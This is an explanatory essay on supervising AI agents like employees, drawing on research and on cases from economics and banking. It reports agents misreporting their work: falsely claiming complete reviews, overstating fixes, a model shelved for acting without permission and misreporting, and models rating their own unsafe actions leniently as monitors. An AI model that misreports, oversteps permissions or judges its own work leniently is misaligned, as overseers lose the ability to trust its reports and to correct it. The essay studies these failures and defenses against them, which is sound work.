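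With the extra weights on, the model flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a quirk and correctly cleared 95.3% of the clean ones. Without them, it reported none of the exploits. An ordinary Llama 3.3 that read the same answers caught 46.1%, but some of that gap may come from training rather than inside knowledge, because the ordinary model had not been trained as a reviewer. The written reviews are stronger evidence of inside knowledge, because they often named the specific quirk even though no quirk appeared in the reviewer's training data. However, the researchers trained each version only once, and the figures are for the best of several prompts.

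Agents in ordinary use often misreport things that their own records plainly show. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, sets of files to review and asked each agent to explain what its review had covered. The files fitted easily within what the models can read at once. A file counted as read if even one distinctive line from it had reached the agent. By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

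In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent's final report was misleading. Most of these reports stated that the review was complete, and the rest did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Each agent had the list of files it had opened in its context throughout. These were ordinary closing reports, not trained confessions, so they do not refute the confessions method, but they show that having the information is not enough to ensure an accurate report.

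Something similar happens outside the laboratory. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 work reports from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or did not support. Of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent announced that it had fixed a database's missing tables, but the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent only then found that its new code threw away every database command, because each batch began with a comment.

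That agent did not know that its repair had failed, and honesty training would not have helped it find out. But it could have known that nobody had yet run the repair. An agent can always report what it has and hasn't tested, even when it can't tell whether the work is right, and this shows readers what still needs checking.

Claims of this sort are also easy to check. Yang and colleagues built a detector that gives GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, the report and the record of the session. The model compares each claim in the report with the record, using a list of common errors as a guide. On 419 reports the detector scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. This supports the optimists on one point, since checking a report of the work seems to be much easier than doing the work. But the check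 requires a record that the agent cannot rewrite, and a report can match the record even when the patch is wrong.

### Who decides what counts as honest

Rewarding honesty directly requires a person or model that can recognise it. OpenAI used a separate model to judge confessions, DeepSeek started from mathematicians' scores, and Dietz and colleagues had a stronger model write the reviews used to train their honest persona. All of these judges are separate from the model being trained, and their blind spots limit what it can learn.

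Suppose the billing agent has subtly weakened a test. If the judge has a 1% chance of detecting this without a confession, but a 10% chance of misreading a confession and marking it down as inaccurate, the agent earns more reward on average by staying silent. Confessing only a few trivial faults would earn it even more. Developers could give the judge more computing time than the agent, or plant known shortcuts in the training tasks so that the judge can check the agent's report against a known answer. Planted shortcuts help only if what the model learns from them carries over to shortcuts that nobody thought of.

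Bottman and Oblomkov worked out when a judge that can verify only one of two verdicts will teach a model to bluff. In their code experiments, the answer "correct" earns a reward *b* without any check, while the answer "buggy" earns *r* only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails. When a program has a bug, bluffing with "correct" always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding such inputs. Honesty earns more on average when *p* × *r* is greater than *b*. One of their models succeeded 73.5% of the time before this training, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*.

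They tested the rule on small models in seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and a task where the model could answer "I don't know". No run above the threshold ended in wholesale bluffing. Below it, models generally started bluffing unless their honest attempts improved fast enough during training to make honesty the better strategy. In one set-up, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could still identify the true answer after the model had stopped giving it.

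Raising the reward for honest verdicts does not fully solve the problem. When *p* × *r* was three times *b*, both of the code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The problem should be worse for subtle faults, because a model that finds a failing input only one time in ten needs an *r* more than ten times *b*, and a reward that lopsided encourages false alarms. It seems possible to train honesty directly, at least in small models on artificial tasks, but the right reward depends on how hard the work is to check.

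### Work that nobody can mark

Mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof complete, and everything they need to judge it is in the proof. Much office work is harder to judge. Whether a refund was wise may depend on what the sales team promised last spring, and whether a letter had the right tone may become clear only when the customer renews the contract or leaves. Two competent managers could give the same letter different scores. DeepSeek's formula would then have no dependable *s*, and a confession judge would have little evidence. Training should work best on the parts of office work that leave a definite trace, such as whether the agent read every file, sent the message it says it sent or got the totals right.

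Some people have become more confident in agents by using them. Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers and publishes research on management, used to expect that people would have to design organisations of agents carefully, much as they build companies. In October 2026 he wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he had been wrong. OpenAI's Codex set up three agents by itself when he asked it to brainstorm ideas for an article, and thirteen when he sketched three teams in a few sentences. He was more impressed by the thousands of OpenAI agents that exchanged about 2.7 million messages over 88 hours and arrived at a proof, not yet formally accepted, for a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI set the goals and changed direction once, and the agents did most of the remaining work. Mollick argues that much of management exists because people guard their territory,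 hold back information and want promotion, and that agents have far fewer of these problems.

This is a practitioner's observation, based on Mollick's own use and published accounts rather than measurements. It concerns how agents divide up work and pass results along, not whether they report truthfully on it. Mollick notes that OpenAI had just shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in testing it acted without permission and misreported what it had done. He calls this a textbook case of the principal-agent problem. He also says he does not know how well self-organising agents handle the long, unglamorous work that takes up most of an organisation's time.

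## The case for managing agents as firms manage employees

Firms have faced the principal-agent problem for as long as they have employed people. They still give new clerks the keys, mainly because the arrangements around the job work more or less regardless of who holds it. Supporters of the employee comparison want the same arrangements around agents. This does not require them to settle whether an agent is honest or judges its own work well, just as a shop can count the till every night without deciding whether a particular cashier is a thief.

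The comparison is popular with companies that sell agents. In the World Economic Forum's *AI at work* (2026), Hala Zeine, chief strategy officer of the software company ServiceNow, says organisation charts will inevitably include agents as formal team members. Jared Spataro of Microsoft expects workers at every level to become "agent bosses" who build, direct and manage agents, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*. Neither forecast includes much detail about how to supervise agents.

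The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, goes into much more detail. It compares introducing an agent to bringing in a new employee. In both cases the firm assesses what the newcomer can do, assigns responsibilities, grants access, arranges supervision, and adjusts the job as trust grows or shrinks. The playbook adds that this is "a structural comparison only", because agents have no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect, and governance has to make up for these gaps. The comparison therefore covers hiring and management procedures, but not most of what employers assume about their employees.

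### Six devices and a billing patch

Most firms use some version of the following methods. The table shows how each applies to a new engineer on the billing team and to the agent that repairs double charges.

| Device | New engineer | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Defined role | The job description covers billing faults but not refund policy. | A written mandate covers the same faults and lists what the agent must hand back. |
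| Limited access | The engineer's account opens the billing code but not the payroll. | The agent can change the billing code but not the tests that guard a merge. |
| Probation | A senior colleague supervises small repairs for three months. | The agent works on a copy of the system, then merges only changes that are easy to undo. |
| Second signature | Another engineer approves any change to what customers pay. | The merge system refuses such a change until someone other than the agent approves it. |
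| Audit | Internal auditors sample past changes. | An inspector samples past merges, using logs the agent cannot edit. |
| Escalation | The engineer asks a manager when the rules are unclear. | The agent stops and alerts a named person when certain conditions occur. |

The World Economic Forum puts all of this into a single document, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. It serves roughly the same purpose as an employee's job description, list of access rights and personnel file combined. Each profile covers one use of an agent, so a model that repairs billing faults and also answers customers' letters needs two. The profile classifies every action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. For any action with serious consequences, it records whether the action can be reversed, what check must come first, who approves it and where to escalate problems. It also names two people, a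 risk owner who agrees to the delegation and an owner who, unlike the agent, is accountable for the results.

Limiting access is the employee control that carries over best to agents, and it may even work better on software than on staff. A company can tell an engineer to stay out of the payroll system, but engineers borrow passwords and remember what they saw in their last job. An agent has only the credentials it receives. The playbook recommends granting the fewest permissions the task allows and enforcing them through the surrounding system rather than through instructions to the model. It also suggests spending caps, since an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill overnight. When one agent calls on another, the second may do only what both have permission to do. A billing agent that lacks permission to merge code therefore cannot get round the limit by asking another agent that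 has it, just as a clerk who may not sign cheques cannot authorise an assistant to sign them.

The second signature also transfers easily to agents, as long as it really comes from somebody else. The World Economic Forum accepts that a person cannot approve everything and that fixed programs can do many of the checks, but it advises against relying on AI alone to guard any critical boundary. A few months earlier, in an article on the previous paper in the same series, the World Economic Forum (2025) expected real-time monitoring to rely increasingly on agents that watch other agents. The two positions are compatible if agents do the monitoring and something other than an agent can stop a merge.

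Before deploying an agent, a company can have it repair a thousand old billing faults for little more than the cost of the computing, a test no employer could set a job applicant. The playbook calls for testing the agent on a replica of the live system, then starting it with narrow permissions. "Promotion gates", fixed in advance, set out the evidence needed to widen them. Results apply only to the configuration that produced them, so a new model or an extra tool may mean another round of tests. People sometimes work harder on probation than afterwards, and the playbook warns that agents may similarly behave deceptively during an evaluation.

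Escalation is the least dependable of the six. An engineer who does not understand the refund rules usually notices and asks, but an agent convinced that customers are clicking twice sees no reason to ask. Rabanser and colleagues found that even recent agents are not always good at giving lower confidence to their failures than to their successes. It is safer to tie escalation to facts that a program can detect, such as a patch changing the file that calculates charges, than to the agent's own doubt.

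The playbook draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners. It does not compare companies that follow its advice with companies that don't, so it cannot show that the advice produces the benefits it lists, such as faster deployment at lower risk. Many firms have not yet named someone to be responsible for their AI. When the software company Asana surveyed 2,025 office workers in Britain and the United States in 2025, a third did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI, ITPro reports. The same article describes a more careful arrangement at the security company eSentire, where 45 analysts asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions over ten months. Only 4% of the questions asked for a recommendation. The analysts mostly used the model as they might use a junior colleague, to interpret evidence and draft text, and made the decisions themselves. However, they only asked GPT-4 to answer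 questions, not to take actions.

### Auditors who depend on the audited

People who compare agents with employees often add that employees cannot be trusted to police themselves, so agents should not be trusted to either. Economists have tested parts of the claim about employees.

One of the best tests concerns factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly emissions audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The fee averaged about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements. In principle, auditors had good reasons to be honest, because the regulator certified them, limited how long they could serve one plant, and could revoke their certification for false reports.

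Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
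- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched those of the engineers earned more.

Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for boiler dust, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the rules.

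Under the new system, such false readings were about 80% less common. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants audited this way was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mostly because the dirtiest had improved. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

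Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported that 39% of plants were just below the dust limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

Auditors in Gujarat were qualified and separate from the plants they audited, but that was not enough, because the plants chose them and they depended on the plants for income. Agents don't pay their reviewers, but they may be able to choose them. On Lopopolo's project at OpenAI, agents request reviews of their own changes from other agents. Suppose an agent can keep asking until a reviewer agrees, and each reviewer independently has a one-in-five chance of passing a particular bad patch. After five requests, the chance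 that at least one reviewer has passed it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The remedy from Gujarat is very easy to apply here. The company assigns the reviewer, and one refusal stands until the agent changes the patch.

### What employees do when nobody checks

The auditors in Gujarat were firms selling a service, under heavy pressure to please their customers. Ordinary staff are more mixed.

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues studied telephone fundraisers at work. The callers earned more when more people promised to donate, so they could profit by recording promises that nobody had made. The company rang some of the supposed donors back to check, and the researchers varied how closely the callers appeared to be monitored. They were testing economists' "rational cheater" model, in which employees shirk whenever they stand to gain more than they lose.

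A significant fraction of the callers did cheat more when there was less monitoring, but a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour at all. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, the two groups' responses differed by 78%, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones, and the callers who cheated more tended to think their employer unfair or uncaring. Some of the misconduct was therefore a response to the employer rather than a fixed trait of the employee, which makes it even harder to screen out at the interview.

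*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes a similar mixture among students hired to identify euro coins. One in ten stole, and monitoring the quality of their work did not change that. Monitoring also did little to improve the work unless mistakes carried a harsh penalty. With or without the penalty, it made the students less punctual, which an employer who checked only the coin work might have missed.

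Control can also lead people to make less effort than they would have made freely. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes a laboratory game in which one player, the worker, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another, the employer, who received double the amount given. The employer could set a minimum before the worker chose. Most workers gave less when the employer did so, and most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. A worker who would willingly have given 30 points, but gives only the required 10, leaves the employer with 40 fewer points. The overall effect depended on how high the minimum was, so control did not always reduce the employer's earnings.

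The game involved small stakes and strangers, and few people resent needing a second signature on a large payment. But the result helps explain why sensible employers leave staff unwatched for much of the day. They have less reason to leave an agent unwatched, because agents are not known to work worse when their permissions are restricted. Companies that treat agents like employees in this respect may supervise them too lightly.

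### The trader who settled his own trades

Barings, a London merchant bank founded in 1762, collapsed in February 1995 because of one employee in Singapore, Nick Leeson. He traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. His job was mainly to profit, at little risk, from small price differences between the exchanges in Singapore and Japan. He also ran the office that settled the trades, so his own staff confirmed them, arranged payment and entered them in the books.

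Leeson put losing trades in an error account numbered 88888 and kept it out of his reports to London. By his own account, he first used it to hide a junior colleague's mistake. As the losses grew, he made larger bets to recover them, while the profits he reported elsewhere made him one of the bank's stars. When the account came to light, the losses were about £827 million, more than the bank's entire capital. The Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1.

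The bank's internal auditors visited Singapore in 1994 and warned that Leeson could both start a transaction and have it recorded as he wished. They recommended dividing the two jobs, but the bank had not properly done so by the time it failed. The bank could also have checked his version of events against other evidence. The Singapore exchange had its own records of the account, and the bank's London office was sending large sums to cover trades that it could not match to any customer.

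Leeson acted, checked, approved and kept the record, as the billing agent does. He meant to deceive, whereas an agent that says it has fixed a fault may just be mistaken. Dividing the jobs helps in both cases, because a settlement clerk who compares the bank's trades with the exchange's list will find an honest mistake the same way as a fraud. Many banks also make traders take two weeks' leave at a stretch, since a colleague who covers the desk may notice anything that needed daily attention to stay hidden. A company could similarly give an agent's work to a different model for two weeks from time to time.

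Many people behave well when nobody is watching, as the callers who ignored the change in monitoring did, so Barings doesn't show that employees in general can't be trusted. But some people behave badly, and employers can't reliably tell in advance who they will be. Leeson looked like one of the bank's best employees. Firms therefore require separation of duties for the job, whoever holds it. Even an accountant with a spotless thirty-year record needs a second signature, and this doesn't mean the firm suspects them of anything.

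This version of the comparison is consistent with the evidence, and it suits agents well. A company that adopts a new model does not know whether it will commit the most serious faults, even if it has behaved well so far. The rule lets the company use the model without first finding out. The rule is not evidence that agents misbehave as often as people, or in the same ways.

### When misconduct pays

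Economists usually trace the theory of deterrence to Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. Suppose that misconduct brings a gain *G*, that the chance of detection is *p*, and that detection leads to a sanction that costs the offender *S*. Misconduct does not pay, on average, when

*p* × *S* > *G*

In Gujarat, an auditor who invents readings saves about 26,000 rupees in travel, sampling and laboratory work, by Duflo and colleagues' estimate. If repeat visits exposed one invented report in five, the sanction would have to exceed 26,000 ÷ 0.2, or 130,000 rupees, to deter the auditor. That is nearly three times the fee for an audit. Withholding the 45,000-rupee fee would be far too little, since its expected cost to the auditor is only 9,000 rupees. A sanction of just over 65,000 rupees would be enough if visits exposed two reports in five, but no sanction would be large enough if there were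 no visits.

The accuracy bonus alone seems too small to have stopped a purely calculating auditor from inventing results. Auditors in the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and those in the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. An auditor who invented everything and was certain to finish in the bottom quarter would have lost 17,500 per audit but saved 26,000. Fear of losing certification probably helped deter fabrication, and some auditors may have been glad to do the job properly once the fee covered it.

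The condition also explains why good pay is a poor substitute for checking. A well-paid employee has more to lose from dismissal, so *S* is larger, but this matters only if *p* is above zero. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

Not everyone makes this calculation, as the callers showed, and firms rely on conscience for much of what they cannot check. The penalty, *S*, may mean nothing to an agent, but a company can still change the other two terms. Removing the agent's permission to delete tests removes the gain from deleting them. Detection is useful even when there is nobody to punish, because an engineer who learns of a bad merge within the hour can reverse it before the next invoices go out.

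## Whether an agent judges its own work as strictly as another's

Having a second person approve work takes up that person's time, so companies are tempted to have the agent that did the work approve it instead. The value of its review depends on whether it judges its own patch as strictly as it would an identical patch from someone else. Researchers can test this quite directly by showing a model the same patch several times and changing only where it appears in the conversation.

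### The same patch in three places

Dipika Khullar and colleagues ran this test on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and published the results in March 2026 as *Self-Attribution Bias*. The models judged actions in three formats:

- In the baseline format, a user's message opens a new conversation, presents the patch and asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the user asks the model to write a patch and rate it, and the model does both in one answer.
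- In the next-turn format, the patch appears in the conversation as the model's previous answer, and the user then asks for a rating.

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. A model that judged only the work itself would give a code patch about the same rating whether or not the patch was presented as its own.

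The researchers used four datasets. The first came from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, and included only faults that an older model had failed to repair. Each model wrote patches and rated their correctness out of ten, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. For the second dataset, the researchers planted comments in the code that encouraged unsafe practices, such as letting outsiders' input run as a command. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these comments, so a careful judge should have objected to all of them. The other two datasets concerned agents that use a computer. One contained 200 written situations, many of them with phishing emails, and the other simulated a company where an assistant could leak confidential documents.

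The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The baseline format scored 0.99, the next-turn format 0.92 and the same-turn format 0.89. This means the judge got about 11 pairs in 100 the wrong way round in the same-turn format, compared with about one in the baseline format. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which is a particular problem for a check meant to stop broken patches.

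The paper is inconsistent about which model these figures describe. The chart's caption says that GPT-5 judged its own patches and that Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches for comparison, but a later passage names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor throughout. The caption fits the design better, so 0.89 and 0.92 are most likely GPT-5's scores. Claude scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in both the same-turn and next-turn formats. That comparison changes which model is judging as well as whether the judge wrote the patches, but a difference in the models' ability can't explain the fall, because the baseline score for self-written patches was also 0.99.

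The bias also changed decisions. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as the judge's own work. In the simulated company, some ratings moved from one end of the scale to the other. Claude Opus 4, for example, sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but they were five to ten times as often towards leniency as towards strictness.

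### What does and does not cause the leniency

Simply telling a model that it wrote the patch had little effect. In a new conversation, a model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The researchers also varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated unsafe code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

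The leniency depended on both the patch's place in the conversation and whether the judge had written it. When the researchers inserted another model's patch as the judge's previous answer, much of the leniency usually disappeared. In the 200 computer situations, however, models were more lenient even though they had not produced the actions. The researchers conclude that models recognise their own output, but the mechanism is unknown to them. One reader suggested separating the effect of seeing the patch twice from the effect of the work that led up to it, which the experiments did not do.

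The bias is easy to miss when a monitor is tested on a fixed collection of patches. Such a collection is convenient because everyone can reuse it and the right answers are already known. But the patches usually come from people or other models, so the test is off-policy, while an agent reviewing itself works on-policy, judging output it has just produced. Suppose a company finds that a pass mark of 7 out of 10 stops nearly every broken patch in its collection. If the agent gives its own broken patches two extra points because they appear in the same conversation, many that deserve a 5 will pass, and the company's test results will not show the problem.

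*Self-Attribution Bias* has clear limits. The tasks were short and simple, none of the models was newer than August 2025, and the AUROC figures come from one dataset. In an online discussion of the paper, Gabriel Wu, who worked on OpenAI's confessions, found it odd that nearly all the other models rated GPT-5's code patches lower than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. He wondered whether the tasks were too easy or the models were poor judges. He also concluded from the charts that models go easier on themselves in the next-turn format, which confessions use. Confession training rewards accurate reports and may counteract this leniency, but the paper did not test models with that training.

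*Self-Attribution Bias* recommends moving the transcript and the action into a new context before asking for a verdict. Developers often prefer a follow-up question, which is cheaper because the provider can reuse the computation already done for the conversation. Charts in the paper's discussion suggest that the new context helps, since models in the baseline format showed little systematic leniency towards their own patches compared with other models' patches.

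### A preference for one's own answers

Reviewing a patch in a new context would help less if models favoured their own work wherever it appeared, because the patch would still be in the model's style. Researchers call this tendency self-preference. It is a bias in choosing between texts by different authors, whereas self-attribution bias changes how a model judges the same action depending on where it appears in the conversation.

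*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that leading models of the time could recognise their own summaries and rated them above others. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, self-preference changed along with it, which suggested that recognition was the cause.

A judge that prefers its own work may be right, if the work is better. Later researchers therefore counted only the cases where the other answer was better and the judge still chose its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in this method too. In all these cases the judge had answered the question worse than its rival, so it may not know which answer is better, and what looks like bias may be a guess.

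To isolate self-preference, the researchers replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior answer from another model and measured how often the judge chose that one. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose its own wrong answers to a set of maths problems 54.1% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B chose its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers slightly more often.

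Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained. On the news summaries that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had used, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

Some larger models still clearly favoured their own answers, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had 23.3 points of self-preference left on a broad test of academic knowledge. Many of the tested models are now two or more years old, and on subjective tasks other models decided which answer was better. Still, the result makes it less likely that an agent will recognise its own patch in a new conversation and approve it because the work is its own. A wrong approval is more likely to come from confusion about a hard problem, which would affect the agent's review of another model's patch just as much.

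### Mistakes that models correct only for other people

A model can also fail to correct a mistake in its own answer that it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot. In its simplest test, the answer given to 1 + 1 is 3. The model points out the mistake when the wrong answer is in the user's message, but often stops without correcting it when the wrong answer is the start of its own reply.

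Tsui defines the size of the blind spot as

1 − (rate of recovery from its own error) ÷ (rate of recovery from the user's error)

The blind spot is the proportional drop in how often a model reaches the right answer when a mistake is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. If a model reached the right answer in 90% of cases when the mistake was the user's, but only 32% when it was in the model's own reply, the blind spot would be 1 − 0.32/0.90, or about 64%. The average over 14 open models, on arithmetic and longer maths problems, was 64.5%. Since the mistake is the same in both conditions, a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. None of the models was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

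Tsui traces the blind spot mainly to training data. Developers mostly use polished answers to teach models how to respond, and the typical example in several popular collections contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that would signal a change of mind. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training contains many such corrections, had either a small blind spot or a negative one, where they corrected their own mistakes more often than the user's.

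The headline figure is weak evidence about agents at work. Tsui planted most of the mistakes himself or took them from other models' solutions, so they were not the kind each model would naturally make. When he took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. He treats this range as a minimum for the share they could have caught. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, and changing the conversation can't provide it.

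More reasoning seems to reduce the blind spot but not self-attribution bias, possibly because the tests differ. Tsui measured whether a model interrupts itself without being asked, which reasoning models often do. Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating, so the model had already been prompted to look again, and it still rated its own work too highly.

### When a second look improves the work

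An agent is often expected to improve its work after rating it. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without outside information, such as a test result, a web search or a hint that the first answer was wrong. The revision can fix a bad answer, but it can also make a good one worse.

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy afterwards is

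*a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *ab*

so revision helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ab*. Suppose the billing agent gets 80% of its patches right, repairs 30% of the wrong ones on revision and spoils 10% of the right ones. The repairs add 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points, and the spoiled patches cost 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 points. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though the agent is three times as likely to repair a bad patch as to spoil a good one. To break even, it would have to spoil no more than 7.5% of its good patches. If 95% of its first patches were right, the limit would be about 1.6%.

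A second attempt also doesn't help on average if the agent can't tell which patches need one. Suppose it picks half of its patches at random and rewrites them from scratch with the same 80% chance of success. It repairs 40% of the bad patches, which adds 8 points to its success rate, and spoils 10% of the good ones, which subtracts 8. Revision therefore helps only if the agent picks out bad patches better than chance or writes better ones on the second attempt.

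Early research claimed substantial gains from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) challenged these claims. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier paper's main finding as that models often fail to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. Some of the earlier gains had come from experiments that used the correct answers to guide the revision. If researchers let a model revise only the answers they know to be wrong, it can't spoil a correct one, so *b* is zero. An agent at work isn't told which of its patches are already correct, so its revisions can make them worse.

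The models that Huang and colleagues tested are long out of date, and later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of self-correction on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets, averaging the results over several models. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised the score on a set of competition maths problems from 75.1% to 81.8%, and on difficult science questions from 18.6% to 40.7%. The second gain may be overstated, because the science questions normally come with four options and the starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing.

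Other methods made results worse. Reflexion, which has a model reflect on its failures before trying again, lowered the score on school maths problems from 86.5% to 67.6% when the researchers removed the outside tools it was designed to use. With the tools, it raised the score to 89.9%. DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers counted as a reasoning model, gained little from any of the methods. The researchers suggest that it already corrects itself while answering.

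Stav and colleagues studied which kinds of task revision helps with. They had five models answer a range of puzzles, exam questions and word games, then reconsider their answers. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, where the model must set each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. These problems can be very hard to solve but are easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on them rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, because it corrected nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers and made none of its right answers wrong.

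The same model's score on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions barely changed, going from 35% to 34.5%, because it corrected about a fifth of its wrong answers but changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. In Codenames, a word-association game, it changed its first clue about 99% of the time and its score fell, though other models improved. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy each type of reasoning problem was to verify, and the types rated easier to verify tended to show larger gains.

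They did not test programming, but Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, did. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 116 recent competition problems. In part of the experiment, each model reviewed its own programs in a new prompt without being able to run them:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 83 of 116 (71.6%) | 106 of 116 (91.4%) |
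| Repaired | 21 of 33 wrong programs | 3 of 10 wrong programs |
| Spoiled | 6 of 83 right programs | 3 of 106 right programs |
| Right after review | 98 of 116 (84.5%) | 106 of 116 (91.4%) |

Claude broke fewer than 3% of its correct programs, but it had so few incorrect ones to fix that these losses cancelled out the benefit. GPT-5.5 had much more room to improve. Some of its improvement may come from solving the problem a second time, since the reviewer received the problem as well as the program.

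Accuracy scores weight all mistakes equally, though some may matter more to a company than others. If the agent only flags doubtful patches without changing them, a false alarm takes an engineer a few minutes to check and no customer pays the wrong amount. An agent that spoils too many good patches to be trusted with revision could therefore still give useful warnings.

### What a new conversation can fix

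Companies shouldn't let an agent merge important changes based on its own review in the conversation where it wrote them. Such reviews are least reliable when the work is broken or unsafe, and the usual tests of a monitor may not reveal this. But much of the leniency researchers have measured comes from the format of the check, which a developer can change without waiting for a better model. Unlike an employer who asks an engineer to review their own patch, a developer can have the agent do the review in a new session, where it has no memory of writing the patch.

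Evidence that a new session finds more errors in practice is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model found 27.1% of the errors when it reviewed the work in a new session, and 28.3% in a single review with the full history of the work. It raised fewer false alarms in the new session, but on a score that combines errors found with false alarms, the difference was too small to rule out chance. A second review in the original session was clearly worse than a review in a new one. It found 22.7% of the errors and raised more false alarms.

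Song originally reported that the new session beat the single review as well, but he withdrew that claim after rechecking his records. An agent session had transcribed the answers instead of saving them raw. In one single-review run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. Song could not confirm that they were the reviewer's unedited output, so he excluded the run, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

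Planting the errors may have hidden part of the benefit, because the model had not made them itself. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker when the judge had not produced the work. A fairer test would use mistakes the model made naturally, with an independent way of finding them.

Even if starting a new session removes all the leniency, the reviewer has to know what the patch is for. It needs the customer's complaint to tell that the fault involves subscription changes, but if it also reads the agent's full explanation, it may accept the theory that customers are clicking twice. The engineer could give it the original complaint, the patch and the company's price list, and leave out the agent's diagnosis and its claim that the job is done. The new session might then notice that the patch does nothing for a customer who clicks once and is still charged twice, unless it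 shares the first session's misunderstanding.

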